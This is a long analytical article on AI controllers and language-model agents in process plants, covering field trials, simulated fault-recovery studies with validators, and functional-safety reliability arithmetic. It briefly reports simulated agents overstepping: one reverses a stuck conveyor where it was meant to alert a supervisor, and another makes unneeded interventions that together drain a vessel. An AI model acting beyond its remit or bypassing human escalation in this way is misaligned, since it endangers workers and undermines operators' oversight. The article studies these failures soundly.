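The AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant also use FKDPP. They control the unit that strips acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from the raw gas. An amine solvent absorbs the acid gases, and steam heats the solvent to release them so that the plant can reuse the solvent. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them one subsection of the unit at a time, and left the existing interlocks in place.

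According to Engineer Live, preliminary results show 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, and far fewer manual interventions. The article gives neither a measuring period nor a baseline, so these figures are weak evidence as yet. Several agents may also interfere with one another, a problem that a single column does not have. If they act on the same circulating solvent, each agent's actions disturb the others, and a policy that performed well alone may perform worse alongside them. Introducing the agents subsection by subsection gives engineers a chance to notice this.

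Evonik has gone more slowly. Its COMPAS models, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. They draw on more than a million precomputed simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing reports that average daily steam consumption fell by 6% after operators of a column that separates 1-butene received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. Operators review each recommendation before changing anything, but the company is working on sending the results to the control system automatically.

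Evonik's own researchers wrote the published study behind the 6%, and they report an association. Steam use could also have changed after the dashboard arrived because the feedstock changed or because operators paid more attention to steam. The figure covers daily steam use in the process, so ranking it against the 40% at Yokkaichi makes no sense. Still, it suggests that a plant can get some of the energy benefit while a person makes every change.

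### Tests against a controller that already works

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier and better-designed comparison on cooling systems in buildings, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a learned controller at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the energy use of up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings and whether each would break any of 24 limits on quantities such as temperatures and flows. The controller discarded combinations predicted to break a limit and usually chose the one with the best energy score from the rest.

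The learned controller and the existing rule-based one ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers ignored the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the rule-based one, which the equipment supplier had tuned beforehand. It saved the least in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines ran close to capacity and the controller had few choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

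Luo and colleagues had no simulator and had to learn from the buildings' own data. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the other readings and often ignored the settings altogether. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action, and the team had to write special tests to catch this. The problem matters for process plants too. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a newer Yokogawa workflow that uses AI to generate the training simulator from two years of a plant's process history. If operators rarely moved a valve in those two years, the simulator could also fail to capture the valve's effect.

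A learned controller did worse in a trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, which Lademann and colleagues analysed in 2026. It ran a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The local controls for pumps and valves stayed in place, and the old control rules took over whenever a storage temperature left its permitted range. The learned controller beat those rules on cost, warmth, efficiency and emissions in simulation, but lost most of that advantage on the real network.

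| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

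The simulation predicted an 18% cut in costs, but in the real test costs rose by about 4% and the factory was colder. The engineers had calibrated the simulator with real measurements, and its totals for electricity and gas over two days were within 6% of the measured values. The test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the temperature shortfall was large.

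The controller behaved oddly in simulation as well. It never used the second heat and power unit, and it kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging without using the hours when electricity prices made generation worthwhile. Lademann and colleagues blame the lack of forecasts among its inputs, the weights in the reward and the discounting of later rewards. The controller acted every three minutes, or 480 times a day. If the discount factor were 0.99 per step, for instance, a saving one day ahead would count for less than 1% of its value.

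The Darmstadt controller had a harder task than the one at Yokkaichi. It had to trade off costs over many hours and outperform rules that already worked, whereas ENEOS chose a job that people still did by hand because conventional automation had failed at it. ENEOS also spent six months comparing the AI's suggestions with the real column's behaviour before letting it control the column. The contrast is only suggestive, because an operating company has little reason to publicise a trial it switched off, while a university has no commercial need to report a success.

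## Can language-model agents run operations or recover from faults?

The learned controller at Yokkaichi only adjusts two valves on one column. Deciding what to do when a pump fails is a broader task, and language-model agents might take over some of it from the control-room operator. Such an agent is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to a plant's data and tools so that it can plan and then propose or take actions.

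### Faults without a written response

Fixed logic pairs conditions with responses, so how well it works depends on which situations its designers anticipated. On the invented tank, the trip closes the inlet at 4.5 m whatever the cause. That prevents a spill but also cuts off the unit upstream. If the outlet pump has failed, starting a standby pump would be better. If the pipe behind the pump is blocked, a second pump won't help and the liquid needs another route. Engineers can program both responses, but they have to foresee each fault and its combinations with others. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant with a library of 18 faults, which allows 153 pairs and 816 sets of three.

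Ordinary control loops don't fill this gap. Suppose deposits build up on a reactor's cooling surfaces (fouling). The temperature loop compensates by opening the cooling valve further, but once the valve is fully open, the temperature rises. Feeding the reactor more slowly would generate less heat, but a separate loop controls the feed, and neither loop can change the other's setpoint. Model predictive control can make this kind of trade-off, but only while its model still describes the plant. If nobody intervenes, the safety instrumented system eventually shuts the reactor down. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that such a shutdown is a poor substitute for a repair, because it loses production and because accidents happen disproportionately during shutdowns and start-ups.

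An operator would work out how to respond to a fault from piping diagrams, procedures, interlock lists and experience, much of it in words. A language model can process the same documents and might suggest a lower feed rate even though nobody programmed that response. It might also name a valve that does not exist or propose more cooling than the valve can deliver. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) therefore do not let the model execute actions. The model proposes an action, and a validator outside the model determines whether it reaches the plant.

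### From an alarm to an approved action

The companion paper *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this works. It splits the operator's task into steps and assigns each one to a separate piece of software. It calls each piece an agent, but only the planning and action steps always use a language model.

Monitoring software first uses conventional statistics to compare temperatures, flows and valve positions with their ranges in fault-free operation. It detects that the cooling valve is open unusually far and passes on the symptom and the type of fault. The experiments take this diagnosis as given, so they do not test whether the language model could have found the fault itself.

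The planning agent then chooses a target state for the plant. Its prompt includes an extract from a knowledge graph, a database that records how the plant's parts are connected (for example, which valve feeds which vessel), which operating modes the plant has, and under what conditions it may switch between them. For the reactor, the target could be to keep running at reduced output.

The action agent turns this plan into commands. On a batch plant, the commands open valves and start pumps. On the reactor, they give the existing PID loops new setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow.

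Next, the simulation agent tries the commands on a digital twin that has the same fault. The validation agent then uses fixed rules to check whether the process stayed within its operating envelope, whether any interlock condition arose, how long recovery took and whether the valves could move as fast as the plan required. If it rejects the plan, it gives a reason, such as an exceeded temperature limit, and the reprompting agent adds that reason to the next prompt. If the agents don't produce an acceptable plan in the time allowed, a safety system takes over with a fixed strategy.

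In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues write the loop as three expressions, slightly simplified here:

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

â ~ π(· | p), with â in A

z = V(x, â, K, M)

In the first line, x is the state of the plant, f the detected fault and K the knowledge graph. R retrieves the relevant part of K, h holds the reasons for earlier rejections, and Φ assembles all of this into a prompt p. In the second line, the language model π produces a proposed action â from the set A of permitted actions. The sign ~ means the model samples its answer, so the same prompt can yield different proposals. In the third line, the validator V checks the proposal using M, a model of the plant. If z is "accept", the action goes ahead. Otherwise the reason is added to h and the loop repeats, up to a fixed number of attempts.

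Generating several proposals helps only if the model's mistakes vary. If each proposal had an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, at least one of five would be acceptable 97% of the time. But a model that misdiagnoses the fault may make the same mistake in all five.

### Two kinds of validator

A symbolic validator checks a proposal against the plant's recorded structure. It can establish that the named valve exists, that the plant is allowed to move from its present state to the proposed one, and that the chosen pumps and valves belong to that state. These checks take almost no computation, so the loop can make many attempts. But they don't cover how the process behaves over time, so "Lower the reactor temperature by five degrees" passes even when the cooling valve is already fully open.

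A simulation-based validator would reject that proposal. It copies the plant's current state into the digital twin, applies the action and calculates the result. This takes longer, so the loop has time for fewer attempts and each rejection has to be informative. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend reporting which limit the action would breach, by how much, and which actuator would be responsible. They consider symbolic checks suited to plants that switch between distinct modes, and simulation suited to continuous processes. Many real faults need both, because recovery involves changing the mode and then choosing new setpoints within the new mode.

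Either kind of validator can only accept or reject, whereas a safety filter adjusts a command until it is safe.

### Results on a mixing module and a reactor

Vyas and colleagues tested the design on two simulated plants. One is a mixing module, modelled on laboratory equipment in Hamburg, that fills three tanks and empties them in turn into a fourth through a main pump or a bypass pump. The other is a stirred-tank reactor with a cooling jacket and three PID loops. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini.

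| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successful runs | GPT-4o-mini: successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing module: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing module: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing module: clogged line | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing module: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing module: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing module: published total | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
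| Reactor: fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reactor: published total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The mixing totals don't match the results for individual faults. Across five faults with ten runs each, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs, or 82%, rather than the reported 85%. The totals may also include the ten fault-free trials that each model completed beforehand. In their discussion, Vyas and colleagues also report 100% success for GPT-4.1-mini across all scenarios, although it failed in two of the fouling runs.

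GPT-4o-mini failed on the mixing module for two reasons. With a weakened main pump, the planning agent correctly chose the bypass route, but the action agent switched on the main pump as well as everything the bypass needed. Of the 184 activations under this fault, 71 were unnecessary. With a faulty sensor, the planning agent often chose the bypass when the main route still worked. Neither model ever left out a valve or pump that the plan required.

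On the reactor, GPT-4o-mini did worst with the stuck cooling valve. It succeeded on the first attempt in four runs, but the other six failed despite feedback. In those six, the fixed fallback had to take over, which may still have kept the simulated plant running. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections for the same fault but always found acceptable setpoints.

The mixing module's success rates are less impressive than they look, because its knowledge graph already lists the right pumps and valves for each state, and a few lines of ordinary code could look them up. To prevent surplus activations, Vyas and colleagues propose restricting the action agent to that list, which would leave the language model even less to decide. In their tutorial, they advise against using language models where a set of rules already captures the problem. The reactor is a better test because it requires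 a trade-off between output and temperature. But a conventional numerical search might also find the answer, given a working simulator and only three setpoints to choose, and the experiments don't compare the two methods.

### How far the tank rises in the meantime

Mean run times were 33 and 41 seconds on the mixing module, and 43 and 52 seconds on the reactor. A single call to the language model took two to three seconds. Retrieving information, simulating, checking and repeating took the rest of the time. A mixing run also includes several successive decisions.

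The level in the invented tank rises by half a millimetre per second at the greatest net inflow. It would rise 1.6 cm during a 33-second run and 2.6 cm during a 52-second run, both small compared with the 50 cm between alarm and trip. The 17 minutes available would allow about 19 of the longer runs. The larger tank in HSE's worked example has five minutes between alarm and trip, enough for five of the longer runs.

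Machines often move much faster than an agent can respond. A press closes in about a second, so an agent that needs 50 seconds can't prevent it from closing on someone's hand. Vyas and colleagues rule out processes with hard real-time deadlines, and the same caution applies to runaway reactions. Even on slower equipment, the delay can invalidate the simulation check, which starts from the plant's state when the agent began its work. If temperatures have changed a lot since then, the validator has approved an action for conditions that no longer hold. Average response times also hide the slowest runs, so a plant needs a deadline after which the fallback acts without waiting for the agent.

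### What the twin can't test

The digital twin can test an action only against faults that someone has modelled. This limitation, which Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, undercuts much of the reason for using a language model. Suppose the outlet pump on the invented tank is so worn that above a certain speed its flow stays at 60% of normal, while the twin models only a healthy pump and a failed one. The agent proposes running the pump faster. The validator approves because this works on the twin's healthy pump, but the level in the real tank keeps rising.

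The loop is therefore best suited to faults that engineers have modelled without writing a response for every combination. That would still be useful because there are so many combinations. If a fault is truly new, the twin's approval is only weak evidence that an action will work. Continuing to compare the plant with the twin's prediction after the action helps, and the tutorial recommends this for slow interventions. The comparison would expose the worn pump within minutes, early enough to try something else on the tank.

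The published tests use the same simulation for the twin and the "real" plant, so the validator's predictions are as good as they can be. The tests therefore avoid the problem of predicting a real plant, which has noisy sensors, worn valves and equipment that differs from its drawings.

### Larger simulations and newer models

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were old by the standards of 2026. Later experiments use newer models and bigger plants, though still in simulation.

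In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz simulate a reactor and distillation column that make about four tonnes of acetone an hour, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. They ran 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. With a validator, agents based on three small models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) reduced this to 5 to 8 stops and avoided roughly half to two thirds of the assumed financial loss.

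The choice of validator mattered most for a fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no validator, 7 with fixed checks of whether an action was justified and permitted, and 15 with a language model as the judge. In four scenarios in which the condenser lost its cooling, a separate search found no single permitted action that would have saved the plant, so a better model could not have saved it with one action. Vyas and Mercangöz froze the simulated plant while the agent was deciding, so their results don't measure its speed.

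Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, ran more capable models in July 2026 on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. The models could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective control functions that engineers had built in advance, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. They could not move valves directly. Their decisions took effect after an assumed three-minute delay, during which the level in the invented tank could rise by 9 cm.

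The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs under basic control. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, kept it within its limits in all 39 runs, at a cost of $2.32 a run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the same for about 7 cents a run. A third model, GLM-5.2, kept the plant within its limits in 37 runs.

However, the plant's conventional advanced control also achieved 39 out of 39, and so did a fixed table of rules that used the same information and permitted actions as the models. In the scenarios that tripped basic control, switching on the existing protective functions was enough. Claude Sonnet-5 named the true cause in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with 2 for the rule table, which could help the people who repair the plant. But a run counted as correct if the right cause appeared at any point, and the models' final diagnoses were less accurate. The benchmark and its control strategies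 have also been public for decades, so the models may have encountered them in training.

Alhazmi repeated the Claude Sonnet-5 runs without a validator and again got 39 out of 39. He concludes that the good decisions came from the model, not the checks. This seems right for these scenarios, but the Llama 3.2 3B results show that it doesn't make a validator unnecessary. A validator that checks each action separately can also miss their combined effect. In one run, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its actions passed the check individually but together drained a vessel and tripped the plant. Across all model configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the right response was to do nothing, and 41 of those 42 runs ended without harm.

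When Claude Sonnet-5 was given only the product's required and measured grades, it missed the mismatch in three of nine runs. After Alhazmi added the difference between the two numbers, the model corrected the grade every time.

No language-model agent appears to have recovered a real process plant from a fault in a published test. Alhazmi writes that no study has measured how much worse such agents perform in a plant than in simulation. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model controlled a water-tank system, a much easier task than handling a fault in a refinery.

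### Agents on a production line

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart connected language models to a physical laboratory production line with modules for storage, transport, processing and testing. An early version, which Xia describes in his dissertation, received 50 tasks in ordinary language and turned them into sequences of operations. The line carried out 88% of these successfully.

Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, went on to build agents that respond to events as they happen. A manager agent divides a task into parts, and each module has its own agent. Software translates sensor signals into sentences, for example saying that a carrier has reached the start of a conveyor. The module's agent reads the latest events together with written operating instructions, then gives a short reason and a command, such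 as running the conveyor forward for 13 seconds. Staff can change how the line behaves by editing the instructions instead of reprogramming it.

The researchers tested the commands on 100 recorded situations, each with one correct answer. GPT-4o was right in all 68 routine cases, which the instructions covered, and in 41% of the 32 unexpected ones, for an overall score of 81%. Llama-3-70B was right in 87% of the routine cases and 50% of the unexpected ones. In one unexpected case, a conveyor would not move forward, and the agent ran it backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. The correct answer was to alert a supervisor. A technician might also have tried reversing the conveyor, so marking every departure from the reference answer as wrong may be too strict. However, if the conveyor had stopped because someone's sleeve was caught in it, reversing it could have caused an injury.

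GPT-4o's reasons in the unexpected cases averaged 4 out of 5 for plausibility, although most of the commands were wrong. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the command is right.

After further training on examples, GPT-4o scored 100% and several smaller models scored more than 90%. But Xia and colleagues appear to have trained and tested the models on the same 100 cases. If so, the scores show that a model can memorise the operation of one machine, but give little evidence of how it would handle an event it hasn't seen.

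Xia and colleagues recommend language models for rare and open-ended situations, and ordinary PLC logic for simple, repetitive work. This division is sensible in principle, since fixed logic handles routine work cheaply and reliably, but in these tests it would have given GPT-4o the cases it got wrong more often than right. For models that score below 100%, they suggest an assistant that proposes the next action and waits for a human supervisor to approve it.

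## How reliable must an AI controller be, and can that be shown?

If the controller on the invented tank fails, the alarm or the trip may still stop the filling and prevent a fire. How reliable the controller must be therefore depends on how often those safeguards would also fail. Engineers treat this as a question of functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511, first published in 2003 and revised in 2016, covers process plants.

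### Worn parts and wrong designs

Both standards distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure comes from physical deterioration, such as a corroded valve spring or a burnt-out circuit. Engineers can't predict when a particular valve will stick, but they can measure the fairly steady rate at which a thousand similar valves stick. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance. If an engineer types 5.4 m instead of 4.5 m as the tank's trip point, the tank will always overflow, at 5.0 m, before the trip acts, however reliable the hardware is.

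According to the first edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), nobody can put a statistical rate on systematic failures because the events that cause them are too hard to predict. The standards instead control these failures through working methods such as independent checks, staff competence and control of changes. *Functional safety* (Generowicz, 2016) recounts that engineers could fully predict how the simple pneumatic and hard-wired safety circuits of the post-war years would behave when a fault occurred. Programmable electronics introduced hidden faults that are difficult to eliminate.

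A learned controller's bad decisions are systematic. A fixed policy doesn't wear out, and it normally makes the same decision when given the same readings. (A language-model agent samples its answers, which adds some chance variation.) The failures still occur at irregular times because the situations that trigger them do. Suppose the policy mishandles dips in the power supply, which happen at the site once every five years on average. The controller then fails 0.2 times a year on average, and an identical backup would fail at the same moment. The company could calculate that rate only if it knew about the flaw, and then it would fix the flaw. For flaws it doesn't know about, it has to infer a rate from the controller's past performance.

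### Four bands of reliability

Each step from one safety integrity level (SIL) to the next makes a safety function ten times more reliable.

| SIL | Function needed once a year or less: how often it may fail when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: how often it may fail dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 | once in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 time in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | once in 1 to 10 million hours |
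| 3 | 1 time in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | once in 10 to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 time in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | once in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, so a SIL 3 logic unit connected to one unreliable valve does not make a SIL 3 trip.

Process plants rarely use SIL 4. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, companies were supposed to avoid it where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and to maintain over the life of a plant. The 2016 edition dropped the special rules for SIL 4 functions. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) attributes this to a prevailing view that process plants should not use such functions at all.

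Machine builders often use performance levels instead, which ISO 13849 defines from PL a, the least reliable, to PL e. These are also based on dangerous failures per hour. PL d covers the same range as SIL 2, and PL e the same range as SIL 3, so a guard interlock on a press at PL e may fail dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours.

### Calculating what the trip must do

Engineers in the process industry usually choose a SIL by layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident scenario, estimate how often it starts, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Comparing the result with a target shows how much risk the remaining safeguard has to remove. After the Buncefield accident, a task group suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to choose SILs for overfill protection. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA)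 analyses of overfill* examined fuel-storage companies' studies for good practice and weaknesses.

For the invented tank, we assume that the control system fails and overfills the tank 0.1 times a year, that the operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and that spilled liquid ignites in 0.3 of cases. The company tolerates a fire 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Without the trip, the frequency of fires would be

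0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 a year

The trip may therefore fail at most 1 in 300 of the times it is needed (0.00001 ÷ 0.003), which falls within SIL 2.

| Controller and alarm | Control failures a year | Alarm response fails | Fires a year without the trip | Trip may fail at most | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, separate alarm | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.003 | 1 in 300 | 2 |
| AI controller, separate alarm | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.015 | 1 in 1,500 | 3 |
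| Ordinary controller, alarm on the same sensor | 0.1 | no credit | 0.03 | 1 in 3,000 | 3 |
| AI controller, alarm on the same sensor | 0.5 | no credit | 0.15 | 1 in 15,000 | 4 |

The 0.5 for the AI controller is an assumption. It could arise if the sensor and valve still failed as often as before and the software also made one dangerous decision every two and a half years.

Connecting the alarm to the controller's sensor raises the demand on the trip tenfold, whereas installing the AI controller raises it only fivefold. A company that worries only about the quality of the AI controller's decisions may therefore overlook the shared sensor, which is the bigger problem. With both changes, the trip would have to reach SIL 4, and the company should redesign the tank's protection instead.

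The figures are less exact than they look. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes LOPA as giving an order-of-magnitude approximation. Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators. A company that rounded the 0.5 up to 1 would need a trip that fails no more than 1 time in 3,000. A trip can also be in the SIL 2 band and still fail too often. One that fails 1 time in 150 is in SIL 2, but it would let through twice as many fires as the first calculation allows.

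### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the controller and the alarm share a level sensor whose reading sticks at 2.9 m, the tank overfills and the alarm stays silent.

Giving the alarm no credit is somewhat harsh, because it can still work when the inlet valve causes the problem. Suppose the sensor causes 40% of the control failures. The alarm is useless in those and fails 1 time in 10 in the others, so the trip can be allowed to fail about 1 time in 1,400 instead of 1 in 3,000. But this calculation is no longer a LOPA. Bridges and colleagues insist that engineers use fault trees or event trees, which model shared causes explicitly, whenever safeguards depend on one another.

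Under IEC 61511, a protection layer within an ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the company designs and manages that system to the safety standard. The 2016 edition allows only one such layer if the control system itself started the event, and two if something else did. According to Primatech, a backup controller that runs alongside the main one and takes over when it fails does not count as independent, because one cause can disable both. Bridges and colleagues apply the same principle to people and let an analysis count an operating shift only once, even if different members would respond.

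AI adds a form of dependence that separate wiring does not remove. A learned controller and a learned fault detector may run on different computers but be trained on the same plant records. If those records contain no example of a blocked outlet, both may misjudge one. Engineers can create the same dependence by training a controller in a digital twin and then using that twin to validate its actions. In a presentation on LOPA, HSE (2016) warned that the method is not well suited to complex systems, in which dependent failures undermine its assumptions. A plant with several AI components seems a clear example of such a system.

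### How a trip earns its number

A trip does nothing for most of its life, so its valve can be stuck for months before anyone finds out. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, which check at regular intervals that the trip works. The average probability that a single trip fails when needed is approximately

PFD = λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous faults that nobody detects between tests, and T is the time between tests. The division by two is there because a fault can begin at any point in the interval and so, on average, stays hidden for half of it. The formula assumes that λ × T is small, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs take very little time.

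If the tank's trip develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and the company tests it annually, the PFD is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. That isn't enough for the ordinary controller, which needs 1 in 300. Testing every three months lowers the PFD to 1 in 400. The AI controller needs 1 in 1,500, so the company would have to test the trip every 24 days.

A second trip with its own sensor and valve is more practical. If the trips are tested annually and their faults are fully independent, both would be out of action about 1 time in 7,500. But if one fault in ten disables both, the pair fails about 1 time in 900, which is still too often. Nearly all of that risk comes from these shared faults, so a third identical trip would hardly reduce it.

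The standard has relaxed its requirements for duplicated equipment. For SIL 3, the first edition generally required three shut-off valves in series, because such valves most often fail by sticking in the dangerous position. Many companies fitted only two. The 2016 edition accepts two, but Generowicz notes that it also requires better evidence for the failure rates used in the calculation.

Maintenance errors can make a safety system much less reliable than its calculated rating. Suppose a technician switches off both trips for a test and, one time in a hundred, forgets to switch them back on, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.01 to the probability of failure, so even a pair rated SIL 3 on paper performs at SIL 1. Bridges and colleagues say that calculations under the safety standards usually leave out such errors, and they illustrate the effect with field data on relief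 valves. At several companies, the relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. The adjacent isolation valves, which disable the relief valves when closed, were wrongly closed 1% to 4% of the time despite being tagged as sealed open.

### The limit on ordinary control

The first calculation's figure of 0.1 control failures a year is close to the lowest that IEC 61511 allows. Unless a control system meets the standard's requirements, a company may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour. That is about one failure every 11 years, which most companies round to one every 10 years.

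Plant staff often object to this limit. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, concedes in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, that the figure is pessimistic, since it implies 10 dangerous failures a year at a small plant with 100 loops. But he defends the limit because people can change an ordinary control loop, or leave it in manual, without the checks that apply to safety equipment. The limit is also where SIL 1 begins for equipment that works continuously, so a company that claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design, test and maintain it as one. HSE uses the same limit to separate ordinary control from safety-related control.

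The limit is the best rate a company may claim for a good controller, and not every controller justifies that claim. Bridges and colleagues require companies to justify the rate for the particular equipment and conditions, since a relief valve in clean gas service, for example, is much more reliable than the same kind of valve in acid. The usual rate of 0.1 a year reflects long experience with ordinary loops. A company that uses it for a learned controller is assuming that the controller is as reliable as those loops, when it ought to show this.

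### Thirty-four years without a failure

The most direct evidence would be a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which drops to 5% when λt is about 3. After t hours without a dangerous failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/t. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a controller with a rate of 3/t or more would run that long without a dangerous failure at most one time in 20.

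| Rate to be shown | Operation needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 a year (the AI controller on the tank) | 6 years |
| 0.00001 an hour (the limit for ordinary control) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 0.000001 an hour (where SIL 2 begins) | 342 years |
| 0.0000001 an hour (where SIL 3 begins) | 3,425 years |

ENEOS reports roughly four years without a failure for its controller at Yokkaichi. That record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.00009 an hour, or 0.75 a year. A controller that failed every two years on average would still have a 14% chance of running four years without a failure. If one dangerous failure did occur, the operating time needed to support the limit for ordinary control would rise from 34 years to 54.

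The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that conventional equipment is reliable. Bridges and colleagues describe plant staff who believe that their control loops fail less often than the published figures, although the site has only 20 years of history. Twenty years without a failure on one loop support a claim of no more than 0.15 failures a year, which is worse than the standard figure. Showing by testing alone that the tank's trip fails no more than 1 time in 300 would take 900 activations without a failure, or 900 years of annual tests.

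Engineers trust the trip anyway because they can calculate its reliability from its parts. Other plants have used thousands of similar valves and sensors, whose failures have physical causes, and the logic between them may be a single comparison with 4.5 m. Engineers can't calculate a neural network's reliability this way, because its individual weights have no failure rates and its behaviour depends on all of them together.

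Testing has limits for all complex software. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, note that only exhaustive testing can prove a program free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that engineers had no way to validate extremely high reliability in systems that depend on complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, yet another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

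An AI controller that only has to match ordinary control needs to be far less reliable than that extreme. Thirty-four years is too long for one column, but many plants could collect that much experience between them. SIL 3 requires a hundred times as much experience, which makes Littlewood and Strigini's argument much harder to avoid.

### What counts as a clean record

The rule of three assumes that the controller, the equipment and the mix of situations stay much the same. If engineers retrain the controller every year, no version collects more than a year of evidence, and a year without failures supports only an upper limit of three failures a year. The earlier record may still count after a small revision, but somebody has to show that the new version behaves like the old one.

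A controller can have a clean record and still fail in rare situations, even if nobody changes its software. A policy that mishandles power dips has a 45% chance of a clean four-year record at a site where dips occur once every five years on average. If the company then moves it to a site with monthly dips, it will fail every month.

The calculation also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, the company needs 68 clean years instead of 34. This is a realistic worry, because Bridges and colleagues find that sites often don't count failures that someone corrected before they did harm. They think a company should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but the industry reports about two.

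An operator might see the tank level climbing towards 4.0 m, close the valve by hand and return to other work. The production records would show nothing unusual, but this still counts as a controller failure in this calculation. If such failures are left out, the controller will look more reliable than it is. A company therefore needs to define a dangerous failure before the trial begins, for example as any occasion on which the controller would have taken the level past 4.0 m if nobody had intervened.

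### Simulated hours and pooled hours

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant can produce 300,000 hours of operation in less than two weeks. A run without failures would show that the controller is reliable in the simulator, but whether it is as reliable in the plant depends on the simulator's accuracy. The learned controller in Darmstadt lost most of its simulated advantage on the real heating network.

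Simulation is more convincing when engineers use it only to test how the controller responds to a disturbance, and use plant records to estimate how often that disturbance occurs. If the controller copes with all of 300 varied simulated power dips, for example, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 100 dips. If plant records show one dip every five years, dips would then cause less than 0.002 failures a year, provided that the simulated dips resemble real ones. Engineers can repeat this for every disturbance on their list in a few days, without endangering anyone, but the method gives no estimate for disturbances that nobody listed.

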